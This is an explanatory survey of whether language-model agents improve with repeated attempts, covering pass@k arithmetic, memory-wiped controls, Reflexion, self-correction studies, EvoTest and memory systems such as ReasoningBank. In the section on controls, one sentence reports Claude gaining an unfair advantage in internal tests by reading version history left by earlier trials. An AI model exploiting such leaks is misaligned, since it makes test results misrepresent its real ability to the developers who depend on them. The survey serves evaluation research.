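# Do language-model agents gain strategic skill from repeated attempts?

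## What counts as an agent getting better with practice?

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. It becomes an agent when someone runs it in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as opening a web page, running code or making a move in a game, then receives the result as text and chooses again. *AI Agents That Matter* notes that older AI research used the word more broadly, for anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, including a thermostat, and that many researchers now treat being an agent as a matter of degree.

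A rising score over repeated attempts at a task does not by itself show that an agent is learning, because several other things can raise the score. This matters for AI risk because developers test a model before they release it, and an agent that gains skill in use could come to do things developers didn't find in testing. The risk would be greater if the agent could combine lessons from small trials into a harmful plan it had never tried.

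### The parts of an agent

A language-model agent combines a model with a harness (or scaffold), the software that supplies tools, instructions and memory. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, normally stay fixed while people use it. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from the AI company Anthropic, points out that any test of "an agent" tests the harness and the model together. A better score may therefore come from better software around an unchanged model.

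The model's context window is the limit on how much text it can take into account at one time. Instructions, past actions, tool results and the model's own reasoning all take up space in it. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (He, 2026) describes how the model recalls the window's contents less accurately as the amount of text grows, so the agent may lose track of information well before it reaches the limit.

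An episode is one attempt at a task from start to finish, after which the task resets. Its trajectory is the full record of what the agent saw and did. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the agent's choice of action as a function of three inputs: its current observation, the task description, and a signal drawn from memory. If the model's weights stay fixed and the task resets completely, only memory can carry anything from one episode into the next. Without memory, the tenth episode would differ from the first only by chance.

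### Where experience can persist

An agent's experience can persist in three places. The easiest is the context window, where the harness keeps the record of earlier episodes for the model to read before acting. No detail is lost to summarization and the effect is immediate, but the record disappears when the session ends and may crowd the window long before then.

The harness can instead write to a memory store, meaning files or a database outside the model that later sessions can read. People can inspect, correct or delete single entries. The store helps only if the agent writes something useful and later finds it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes how stale and conflicting entries build up as a store grows, until a useful memory ranks so low in the search results that the agent no longer retrieves it.

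The third place is the weights. Developers can fine-tune a model, that is, train it further on records of past attempts. Whatever it picks up is then available without any looking up, and may extend beyond the cases that taught it. But the training costs computing power, it can damage abilities the model already had, and nobody can easily find one bad lesson among the weights and remove it. (The survey counts a fourth place, the model's intermediate internal states, which a system can save and reload. These work only with the model that produced them and are hard for people to read.)

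Experience can also move from stored records into the model itself. *ENGRAM* (2026) trains stored experience into the weights, and allows the original records to be deleted only after comparing the updated model without the store against the old model with it. This is a sensible check on whether the updated model has learned what was in the records.

An agent with none of this is stateless, meaning it keeps nothing from one session to the next. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's engineers describing this as normal in long projects, where each new session "begins with no memory of what came before".

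### Four things that look like improvement

Suppose an agent does badly in its first episode and well in its tenth. A game built to test agents in *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates what might have happened. The agent serves dishes to a king with fixed but hidden tastes, and learns about them only from what the king accepts or refuses.

An agent choosing dishes for a king may succeed after repeated attempts because it has had more tries, even if its ability hasn't changed. If it chooses blindly, it will eventually serve an acceptable dish. It may also remember that the king liked the dish at the top of the menu and serve the top dish again, which works only while the menu stays the same. An agent that has worked out the king's tastes has learned a rule it can apply to a menu it has never seen.

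Strategic skill is the broader ability to choose what to explore, plan several steps ahead, and adapt when conditions change. In the king's dining room, an agent with this skill would vary one property of the dish at a time, so that it learned something from each refusal, and would start testing again if the king began refusing old favourites. It should also do better with a different king, and perhaps in a different game.

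An agent can know the rules of a game and still play it badly. In another of the games, an agent must assign the guests of a haunted inn to rooms without breaking taboos. Li and colleagues describe a run in which the agent stated the relevant taboos correctly, then gave each guest whatever safe room was free, and had no safe room left for the last guest. They also describe agents that found a tolerable method and stopped looking for a better one.

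Other researchers distinguish these skills in a similar way. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a set of small puzzle worlds that come without instructions, is meant to test how well an agent explores, builds a working model of the world, sets goals, and plans while adapting to change. Building the model is close to learning a rule, and the rest is mostly strategy. Strategy is hard to measure, though, because in a simple enough game an agent that knows the rule will score just as well without any strategy.

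### The arithmetic of trying again

More draws can do a surprising amount. Take an agent that succeeds on 20% of its tries, each independent of the others. It fails ten times in a row with probability 0.8 to the tenth power, which is about 0.11. So it succeeds at least once in ten tries about 89% of the time, and it has learned nothing: its eleventh try still has a 20% chance. For a success rate p and k tries, the chance of at least one success is

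pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

where pass@k is the name researchers give to this measure.

In practice nobody knows p exactly. Putting an observed success rate into the formula gives, on average, too low an answer, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows. The standard remedy is to run n tries, with n at least as large as k, count the c successes, and work out what share of all possible groups of k tries contains at least one of them:

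pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of 50 successes in 200 tries, for which the estimated chance of at least one success is 25% in one try and about 94% in ten.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had an agent try to fix reported faults in real software. It made up to 250 attempts at each fault, and no attempt drew on any other. The agent fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt. With 250 attempts, at least one succeeded on 56% of the faults.

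The 56% is also lower than the formula gives if every fault has the same 15.9% chance of being fixed on each try. Ten tries would then have fixed 82% of the faults, and 250 would have fixed practically all of them, so the faults must differ a great deal in difficulty. The same holds for a much newer model. In *Hippo* (2026), an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol without memory succeeded on 64.3% of its attempts at tasks on four websites, and solved 73.6% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts. If the tasks had been equally difficult, it would have solved more than 99% of them. The formula therefore has to be applied to each task separately before the results are averaged. For example, an agent that succeeds 40% of the time on half its tasks and never on the rest has an average success rate of 20%, but with ten tries at each task it will solve only about 50% of them.

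The number of tasks an agent has solved at least once can never fall, so a rise in that number is no evidence of learning. But if an agent with memory solves tasks that many independent attempts had left unsolved, learning is a much better explanation than the extra attempts alone.

Repeated sampling is also useful in practice only if something can pick out the successful attempt. A test suite can do this for software. On a set of mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues found that going from 100 samples to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the best gain from automatic methods of choosing an answer was from 40.50% to 41.41%. An agent that has learned doesn't need this selection step, because its next single try is better. It should also be more reliable. Anthropic's guide compares pass@k with the chance that all k tries succeed.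 That chance rises as the agent learns but falls with more tries, and is only about 42% over three tries for an agent with a 75% success rate.

### Controls that isolate learning

Researchers report a learning gain either as the improvement from early episodes to late ones or as the improvement over a memory-wiped control, which is the same agent on the same tasks with its stored experience erased before each one. The comparison with a control is usually safer. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) explain in *Continual Learning Bench* that scores may rise only because the later problems were easier, and that a strong model can score well throughout without learning anything. Running the same system on each problem with and without its stored experience cancels out the problem's difficulty and the model's initial ability.

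*The Compliance Trap* (2026) separates the effect of a second attempt from the effect of memory. One mid-sized model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 22.5% of a set of long tasks at the first attempt. A second attempt without memory raised the total to 25.1%, and a second attempt with helpful memory raised it to 53.7%. The extra attempt therefore added 2.6 percentage points, and the content of the memory added another 28.6. Memory can also make little difference. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026), an agent that wrote database queries scored 54.0% with a simple memory of its own past work, but it scored 52.4% with none, so the first score means little without the second.

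*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared agents that kept their memory on AI research tasks with a control whose memory was erased, and the control sometimes did better. Memory helped when it preserved finely tuned code that was hard to rewrite, but hurt when it kept an agent on an approach that agents starting fresh dropped for a better one.

Such a control is easy to get wrong. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage in some internal tests by reading the version history left by earlier trials, so information passed between attempts that were meant to be separate. Memory also makes the model's input longer, which can change its behaviour whatever the notes contain, so a careful experiment might give the control an equal amount of irrelevant text.

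Noise is another problem, probably the most common one in small studies. Renor (2026), in *One Run Is Not Enough*, ran a small coding agent twice on the same 48 tasks, without memory or any changes between runs, and 9 of the tasks changed outcome. Reminding the agent of its latest finding within a task seemed to raise its success rate by 8 percentage points on those 48 tasks but lower it by 10 points on 50 others. Across all 98 tasks, the agent solved 47 with the reminder and 48 without it.

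Comparing an agent with a memory-wiped control can show that experience helped, but not whether the agent recalled answers or understood the rule. Distinguishing the two requires changing the task. Researchers can keep the rule the same but change the details so that no stored answer fits, as with a new menu for the same king. They can also test for transfer, meaning better performance on tasks or situations the agent has not seen before. If the experiment is well controlled, the results should be roughly as follows.

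| What the agent gained | Same task again | Fresh version, same rule | Unfamiliar task |
|---|---|---|---|
| More draws only | No better on any one try | No better | No better |
| A remembered answer | Better | No better, perhaps worse | No better |
| A rule | Better | Better | Little or no better |
| Strategic skill | Better | Better | Better |

Combining results from the tasks an agent learned from with results from unseen tasks makes the agent look better at new tasks than it is. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) reports results on the tasks that supplied an agent's tips separately from results on unseen ones, and treats larger gains on the source tasks as expected. An experimenter can test the adaptive part of strategic skill by changing the rules midway. Asawa and colleagues do this by renaming a database's tables halfway through a run, so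 that an agent relying on its old notes makes mistakes until it notices the change.

### Why familiar tasks mislead

All of these tests assume that the agent learned the lesson from practice. But language models are trained on an enormous amount of text, and Li and colleagues object that when an agent improves at a familiar kind of task, nobody can tell whether it learned a new rule or recovered one it already had from training. *ARC-AGI-3* gives an example from an earlier series of puzzles, which present coloured grids as grids of numbers. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think named the right colours in its reasoning when given only the numbers, although the prompt didn't name the puzzles or explain which number stood for which colour. Its training data very likely included many such puzzles.

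Comparing an agent with a memory-wiped control does not entirely separate skill gained through practice from skill gained in training. Imagine an agent that realises after two episodes that an unnamed game is a disguised version of Minesweeper, and plays well from then on. The control has to recognise the game afresh every time, so the comparison will show a real gain. But the agent learned only which game it was playing, and already knew from training how to play it.

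Researchers usually try to rule out prior knowledge by inventing tasks that training cannot have covered. In one game by Li and colleagues, stealing a coworker's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. Asawa and colleagues gave their database obscure table names and stored the prices of electronics in cents but other prices in dollars. But most real work mixes the familiar and the new, so an agent's progress in an office with strange rules may be a poor guide to its progress in an ordinary one. Invented tasks also lose their novelty. The ARC Prize Foundation warns that developers can have a model generate puzzles resembling a public test, millions if necessary, solve them and train on the solutions, after which even an unseen puzzle is no longer really new to the model.

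## Do retries and written self-criticism improve the next attempt?

The simplest way for an agent to learn from a failed attempt is to write down what went wrong and read the note before trying again. This often helps, but how much depends mainly on the feedback the agent gets. The next attempt is usually much better when a test or a judge identifies the mistake. If the agent has to guess, a plain retry may work about as well, and a wrong guess can make later attempts worse.

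### How Reflexion works

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known version of this idea. An actor, which is an ordinary language-model agent, attempts the task, and an evaluator scores the attempt, often only as a success or a failure. If the attempt failed, a language model reads the trajectory, the score and any earlier notes, and writes a short reflection on what went wrong and what to do differently. The harness stores the reflection, resets the task and puts the stored reflections into the actor's prompt for the next attempt. The loop ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt or no attempts remain. The model's weights never change, and the memory holds only the last one to three reflections because context windows were small at the time.

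In one published example from ALFWorld, a set of household tasks that the agent carries out by typing commands, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It searched the drawers, found a mug next to a lamp on desk 1, and picked the mug up. Then it went to desk 2 and twice tried to switch on a lamp that wasn't there. It wrote in its reflection that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on desk 1. In the next episode it went straight to desk 1, took the mug, switched on the lamp and succeeded.

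This reflection wrongly blamed the failure on the order of the search. The agent took the mug first in the second episode too, but succeeded because it now knew where the lamp was. Remembering the lamp's location would be useless in a room with the furniture rearranged, because the agent had not learned a rule for finding it.

### The original results

Shinn and colleagues ran Reflexion on 134 ALFWorld tasks. The evaluator was a simple rule that ended an attempt if the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. With reflections, the agent solved 130 of the tasks over 12 rounds of retrying. The baseline agent, which retried after each failure without a reflection, stopped improving after six or seven attempts and finished about 22 percentage points lower. Both agents had extra tries, so those alone cannot explain the gap.

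The second test was HotPotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. On 100 questions, an agent using GPT-4 went from 39% to 51%, and one using an older model, text-davinci-003, went from 30% to 55%. In a variant where the agent received the relevant articles, a reflection raised the score by 8 points more than showing the agent its last attempt did. The evaluator in these tests compared each answer with the correct one, so the agent always received an accurate signal about whether to try again. Agents without reflections never solved a question on a later attempt that they had failed on the first. This is odd because the model's answers vary from one try to the next. A later experiment contradicted this result.

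On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-4 solved 80.1% alone and 91.0% with Reflexion, which had the agent write its own tests and revise its program when one failed. On MBPP, a similar set of problems, Reflexion lowered the score from 80.1% to 77.1% because the agent often stopped with a faulty program that had passed its tests. About 16% of the programs that passed the agent's tests on MBPP were wrong, compared with about 1% on HumanEval.

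Shinn and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed on 50 hard Rust programming problems. GPT-4 alone solved 60% of them. Adding tests without written reflections made no difference, adding reflections without tests lowered the figure to 52%, and adding both raised it to 68%. Without tests, the agent couldn't tell when its program was already correct, so it damaged working code. Each 8-point difference is only four problems, fewer than the number that changed outcome between Renor's two identical runs. But the harm from reflecting without tests fits what other researchers found later.

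Reflexion failed on WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must buy a product that matches a customer's request. Shinn and colleagues stopped after four attempts at 100 requests because the agent showed no sign of improving and its reflections were not useful. They concluded that the method struggles on tasks that require a lot of varied exploration. An agent that has bought the wrong lamp may know only that it was wrong, which gives it little help in choosing among the shop's thousands of others.

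### Why the source of feedback matters

The evaluator in the HotPotQA test knew the right answers. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared self-correction with and without that knowledge. They had models answer questions, criticise their own answers and answer again. In one version the process stopped as soon as the answer was correct, while in the other the model had to decide whether to keep its answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

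| Model and test | First answer | Revised, stopping when correct | Revised twice, no outside signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, HotPotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

The stopping rule prevents the score from falling, because the model never revises a correct answer. It can also raise the score of a model that learns nothing from its own criticism, because ruling out the first choice on a multiple-choice question makes even a random second guess more likely to succeed. Without the correctness signal, the models often couldn't tell a good answer from a bad one, and GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

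Huang and colleagues found that a poor first prompt can also produce false gains. In one writing task from earlier research, the revision request contained instructions missing from the original request. When they added those instructions to the original request, the first answers scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

Whether revision pays can be worked out from three numbers. Let a be the share of first answers that are correct, r the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and h the share of correct answers that it breaks. Then

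change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × h

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) applies this formula to 29 open-weight models, which anyone can download. On school mathematics, the small model Llama-3.1-8B started at 17.4% accuracy. Revision fixed 35.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled 19.1% of its correct ones, for a gain of 25.5 points. With the same two rates, a model that started at 90% would lose almost 14 points, and one that started at about 65% would break even. A strong model therefore has less to gain from revising, and must spoil a much smaller share of its correct answers to avoid losing accuracy. In the same tests, revision without feedback lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no reading questions and for 10 of 28 on school mathematics.

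Newer models do better where they can check their own work. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models to make logical formulas hold by assigning true or false to each variable, a task where solutions are hard to find but easy to check. After one revision, Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 75.6% to 93.6% and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%, and neither changed a correct answer to a wrong one. On multiple-choice reasoning questions, though, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 35.0% to 34.5%. In the word game Codenames, it replaced 99% of its clues when asked to reconsider them, and its score fell.

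The general claim that language models cannot correct themselves is too strong in 2026. A model that can reliably check an answer in effect supplies its own feedback. But Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with generating a second answer and checking both, so the gain on the logic problems may come partly from the extra try.

### Reflection against a plain retry

A fair comparison starts from the same failed attempt, gives one copy of the agent a reflection and lets another start again without any added information. Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *DecompGym* with 12 GPT, Claude and Gemini models. The models wrote programs that had to use a prescribed mathematical method to solve large planning problems, such as where to open warehouses. Automatic checks tested each program's output, and another language model read the code to see whether it used the method.

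Of 972 first attempts, 119 failed. The next attempt succeeded in 94 of these cases with a written reflection and in 67 without one. After up to ten attempts, the totals were 117 and 110. Reflection mostly made success come sooner, since most of the failed cases eventually succeeded without it. Two of the strongest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, solved every problem on the first attempt, so the test couldn't measure whether they learn from failure.

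After a reflection, the next attempt succeeded far more often when the judge had explained why it rejected the code (41 of 44 cases) than when the agent was told only that its solution wasn't good enough (25 of 64). The reflecting agents also saw the judge's reasons and their own earlier code, while the agents that started again saw neither. Much of the gap between these two groups therefore comes from that information rather than from self-criticism.

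The same experiment includes a case where more attempts did not replace feedback. Claude Sonnet 5 often declared its solution the best possible without proving it. On one problem it did this in all ten independent attempts, but when given the judge's explanation, it corrected the mistake on the second attempt. Repeated sampling works on failures that are partly due to chance, and this one was not. However, almost all of these unproved claims came from this one model. If the judge had accepted them, reflection's lead on the second attempt would have shrunk from 27 cases to 8.

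*VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with less informative feedback. It gave three small, recent models up to six attempts at each task on WebShop and on MiniWoB, a set of simple web-page tasks. Reflexion beat plain retries in four of the six combinations of model and test. On WebShop, GPT-5.4 nano reached 39% with plain retries and 55% with reflections, so Reflexion can now help on a test where it failed in 2023. GLM-4.7-FlashX reached 50% with plain retries and 46% with reflections on the same requests, although that difference could be chance. Two newer methods of writing notes, adapted to this setting, were also better than plain retries in some combinations and worse in others.

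They also repeated the ALFWorld and HotPotQA experiments with GPT-4o-mini. On ALFWorld, the agent solved 76.1% of the tasks within six attempts with its reflections and 74.6% without them, a difference of two tasks. On HotPotQA, it solved 49% of the questions within five attempts with reflections and 50% without. Retrying without reflections solved 14 questions that the agent had failed at first, whereas Shinn and colleagues had reported none. These results make the large gains of 2023 look fragile, but they don't prove the earlier numbers wrong, because the model and settings were different.

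On ALFWorld, reflection changed what the agent did on its next attempt, but it solved only slightly more tasks than plain retries. The agent solved 15 tasks only with reflection and 13 only with plain retries. Bai and colleagues estimate that it repeated the exact same failed sequence of actions about 11% of the time when it could see its reflections and 38% of the time when it could not. Exact repeats never succeeded, but most of the changed attempts failed too, so the agent was using its notes without getting much closer to a solution.

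Neither experiment held total computing equal. Bai and colleagues matched the number of attempts, but writing reflections takes extra computing. Cheng and colleagues found that reflection increased the amount of text processed for nine of the 11 models they could compare. For Claude Sonnet 5 the increase was about 27%, though it finished sooner because it needed fewer attempts. A strict comparison would use that extra computing for more plain retries, which would probably narrow reflection's lead further.

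Huang and colleagues tested a different kind of criticism, in which several copies of a model debated a mathematics problem. They compared debate with a majority vote among the same number of independent answers. With nine answers each, debate scored 83.0% and voting 88.2%. *Behavioral Controllability of Agentic Models for Information Extraction* (2026) reports only modest gains from model-written reflections under a fixed number of retries. Reflecting in the middle of a task seems to help even less. In *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (2025), an agent scored 55.8 without reflection, 55.2 with it, and 56.4 when it reflected only at the most critical steps, though differences this small may be noise.

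### EvoTest and the Jericho games

Reflexion changes only the notes in the prompt. *EvoTest* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) revises almost everything about the agent except the model's weights. The paper also introduces a benchmark for repeated attempts, built from six text adventures, including *Zork*, in the Jericho collection. The agent types commands such as "open door", reads what happens and scores points for progress. Each episode lasts up to 110 steps, and then the game resets to the same starting state.

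The benchmark's measure is the average score per episode as a share of the maximum. For K episodes with scores R(1) to R(K), and a highest possible score R_max, it is

AUC = (R(1) + ... + R(K)) / (K × R_max)

AUC (area under the curve) does not rise just because the agent plays more episodes, unlike a count of tasks solved at least once.

After each episode, a second model called the evolver reads the whole transcript and proposes several new versions of the agent. It can rewrite the agent's instructions, for example by adding a warning against walking in circles. It also adds to the agent's memory a record of actions that raised the score and sequences that made no progress. It can change settings, such as how randomly the agent chooses its words, and rewrite the routines that control when the agent consults its memory. One of these routines is a small program that condenses the game so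 far into a list of milestones.

The system then has to pick a version for the next episode, and it chooses the one with the highest value of

average score so far + β × √(log N / (1 + n))

where N is the number of episodes played, n is the number of times the system has tried that version, and β sets how strongly it favours untried ones. The previous version stays among the candidates, so the system can return to it if a revision turns out badly.

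He and colleagues compared EvoTest with ten other methods. The table shows a selection. Gemini 2.5 Flash plays in every row except the one for reinforcement learning. That method uses a different model, Qwen3-32B, and adjusts its weights after each episode.

| Method | *Detective* | *Library* | *Zork1* | Average of six games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Past transcripts in the prompt | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
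| Reinforcement learning | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| Reflexion | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| EvoPrompt (revises only the instructions) | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| EvoTest | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.47 |

Reflexion looks much better here than in the comparisons with plain retries. It scored nearly three times as high as the agent that didn't learn, while putting past transcripts in the prompt barely helped. Evidently the agent needed an interpretation of the transcripts as well. The games also give unusually good feedback, since they respond to every command in words and award points along the way. They start from the same state each time, so whatever the agent discovers remains true in later attempts.

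EvoTest outperformed Reflexion, but about four fifths of its advantage came from *Detective* and *Library*, the two games it won. On two of the others it led by only 0.02. Rewriting the instructions mattered most, since removing that step lowered the *Detective* score from 0.94 to 0.52, while removing the memory lowered it to 0.82. Replacing the evolver used in the main results, OpenAI's o3, with the much smaller Qwen3-8B lowered the *Detective* score to 0.68.

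These results are good evidence that an agent can learn a particular game without any change to its weights, but weak evidence that it gains strategic skill. The agent can learn from EvoTest's memory that a certain command worked before in exactly the same situation, and over several episodes such hints could add up to a walkthrough. He and colleagues did not test whether mastering *Detective* gave an agent a better start on *Library*. On *Zork1*, where a good score requires long planning, even the best method averaged about a seventh of the possible points.

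### When a wrong explanation becomes a rule

Reflection typically fails when an agent knows that it failed but not why. The agent writes a plausible explanation, which goes into the prompt for the next attempt. It acts on that explanation, fails again, and responds to the new failure by writing much the same explanation.

*Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) found that an agent's written reflections on its failures sometimes kept repeating the same mistake. It examined the published records of Reflexion's ALFWorld runs with GPT-3.5. In one task, the agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave, even though every episode began with the correct task. Of the 50 tasks that needed at least one reflection, 16 had reflections that mostly repeated earlier ones. None of the 121 reflections on those 16 tasks mentioned the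 right object.

Bad notes may be a result of a task being hard, not the reason the agent fails it. To test this, Dixit and colleagues ran a control on the 16 tasks with the agent's memory wiped. The agent solved two tasks on the first try that had taken seven and eight attempts with notes. It still failed the other 14 within ten attempts, so only two tasks give direct evidence that the notes did harm. Accurate notes may not be enough to solve the tasks, since GPT-4o-mini, a slightly newer model, named the right object in all of its reflections but solved only two of the 16.

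An agent can draw the wrong lesson from a failed attempt, and the error can be hard to spot. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) describes an agent handling travel bookings under a rule that customers may not pay for changes with travel certificates. When the system rejects such a payment, the agent might conclude that it did things in the wrong order, and save advice to reorder the steps and try the certificate again. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) gives the example of an agent that used up all its allotted steps on an exhaustive search, then recorded the search as a successful strategy.

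Long tasks make the diagnosis harder, because the mistake may come well before the visible failure. In one board game in *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026), the agent lost after running out of legal moves and having to pass. In its reflection, the agent correctly noted the forced passes but missed the earlier moves that had led to them. In another game, the agent's notes contained the right ideas and grew after every loss, but the agent still got into nearly the same trouble in the next episode.

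One remedy is to tell the agent what failed so that it doesn't have to guess. Dixit and colleagues wrote a program that found the commands that had no effect and listed them in the prompt asking for a reflection. The share of reflections naming the right object rose from 0% to 86%, but the agent solved only three of the 16 tasks. Developers can also train a model to write better reflections by rewarding those that lead to a successful retry, as in *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (2025).

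Another remedy is to keep the agent from committing all its remaining attempts to one explanation. On ALFWorld, Bai and colleagues got their best result, 81.3%, by hiding the reflections from the agent on about a quarter of its retries, though the improvement in the final score could be due to chance. They then had a model list several rival plans after each failure and divide the remaining attempts among them. After one failed purchase of make-up, the model assigned three of the five remaining attempts to a different product and two to rechecking the options on the first. On the next attempt, the agent bought a different product and succeeded. This method outperformed plain retries by 1.6 to 17 points in all six combinations of model and test.

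Moghe and Chin (2026), in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, found the same thing on coloured-grid puzzles, where the agent must work out a hidden rule from a few examples. Letting the agent refine its proposed rule in response to errors added only 0.75 percentage points to the score. The score rose from 57.5% to 67.25% when the agent could drop the rule and look for a new one, at about 2.5 times the cost per puzzle.

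## Do notes and skill libraries carry lessons from one task to another?

Agents that keep a record of past work usually do better on later tasks if the tasks are similar. In the experiments on retries, the agent faced the same task each time, so a note that the lamp was on desk 1 was enough. When every task is different, the agent needs lessons that still apply in the next room or on the next website. Full records of past successes often provide these better than written advice does. Memory can also make an agent perform worse than it would with none, especially after the facts have changed.

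### What an agent can store

Suppose an agent has looked up the prices of one brand of phone charger in an online shop. It could save the experience in any of four forms.

| Form | What the agent might keep |
|---|---|
| Executable skill | A program that searches the shop for any brand and returns names and prices |
| Saved trajectory | Every page it saw and every action it took |
| Workflow | "Type the brand into the search box, press Enter, read the names and prices" |
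| Distilled advice | "Make sure the search has finished before reporting that a product is missing" |

The best-known library of executable skills belongs to *Voyager* (2023), an agent that played the building game Minecraft. One part of the system chose the next goal, another wrote a JavaScript program to reach it, and a third checked the result. As *VoyagerVision* (2025) explains, the checker might report that the agent had too little iron for a sword, or that the game has no copper swords, and the agent would try again with that feedback. The system added working programs to the library, and later programs could build on them. The agent could use its library for new tasks in a new Minecraft world, where other methods of the time struggled. Minecraft's rules are the same in every world, which helped because a program for making a sword still works in a new one.

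*Agent Workflow Memory* (2024), or AWM, stores reusable routines called workflows. A language model extracts them from the agent's past tasks, leaving out details specific to one task, such as the brand of a charger. The harness then adds the most relevant workflows to the prompt for a new task. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) points out that the store stays compact because it grows with the variety of workflows rather than the number of tasks.

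Systems that distil advice differ mainly in how they edit it. In *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (2025), the model maintains a short collection of tips, partial solutions and code. After each task, it keeps what seems useful and changes or removes the rest. ACE, the method of *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), builds a longer "playbook", with separate steps for attempting tasks, reflecting on the attempts and editing the lessons.

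### Saved successes as examples

*Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian, 2025) tested a simple memory that keeps every successful trajectory and discards every failure. The agent ran on the small model GPT-4o-mini and started with a few examples written by people. As it worked through a set of training tasks, it added its successes to these examples. Before each decision, the harness found the most similar parts of past trajectories and put them in the prompt.

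The final test used new tasks from the same three benchmarks: ALFWorld's household tasks, database queries, and Wordcraft, a game of combining elements to make new ones. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Examples available to the agent | ALFWorld | Database queries | Wordcraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human examples, one attempt | 73 | 75 | 55 |
| Human examples, best of three attempts | 92 | 80 | 64 |
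| With all of its own successes, one attempt | 89 | 79 | 64 |
| With selected successes, one attempt | 93 | 82 | 69 |

One attempt with saved successes did as well as two or three attempts without them. The control agent also had examples in its prompt, so a longer prompt alone does not explain the gain. On ALFWorld, the saved successes helped about as much as switching to the larger model GPT-4o, which solved 88% with the human examples alone. But the returns diminished quickly. The agent reached 84% on ALFWorld after 100 training tasks and needed 3,500 to reach 89%.

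Some of the saved successes made later attempts worse. The agent had sometimes succeeded in spite of a bad decision, and the example then led it to make the same decision again. Sarukkai and colleagues therefore gave each trajectory a score based on what happened when the agent used it:

Q = (o(1) × f(1) + ... + o(n) × f(n)) / (f(1) + ... + f(n))

Here o(i) is 1 if the agent succeeded at task i and 0 if it failed, and f(i) is the number of times the harness retrieved the trajectory during that task. For the last row of the table, they grew five databases in parallel, regularly replaced the worst with a copy of the best, and then kept the highest-scoring trajectory for each training task. The score is rough because a trajectory retrieved mostly for easy tasks will look better than it is. Even so, on ALFWorld and Wordcraft, databases of high-scoring trajectories beat databases of low-scoring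 ones.

### ReasoningBank step by step

Keeping only successes discards whatever an agent could learn from its failures. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that distils advice from both. Tasks arrive one at a time, and the agent never sees the correct answers. The system follows five steps for each task.

1. The harness finds the past tasks most similar to the new one and adds the lessons from them to the agent's instructions.
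2. The agent attempts the task.
3. A language model reads the trajectory and judges whether the agent succeeded.
4. A language model writes several lessons. From a success it draws strategies that worked, and from a failure it draws mistakes to avoid. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of detail.
5. The harness adds the lessons to the store, without changing or deleting older ones.

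Ouyang and colleagues tested this on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites such as a shop and a discussion forum. They compared it with no memory, with AWM, and with Synapse, an earlier system that stores whole trajectories. The table shows the percentage of about 680 tasks that each agent completed.

| Model | No memory | Stored trajectories (Synapse) | Workflows (AWM) | ReasoningBank |
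|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 42.1 | 44.1 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 53.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 42.6 | 40.8 | 46.3 |

On WebArena, agents using ReasoningBank scored 4.6 to 8.3 percentage points higher than agents with no memory and 3.7 to 6.7 points higher than agents that stored trajectories. They also took slightly fewer steps per task, for example 8.3 instead of 9.7 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. On tasks that involved fixing faults in real software, ReasoningBank improved on no memory by 4.6 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.4 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. These improvements are useful, but some of the gain on WebArena probably comes from knowledge of particular websites, since each of the four main sites has more than 100 tasks and the agent keeps returning to the same pages.

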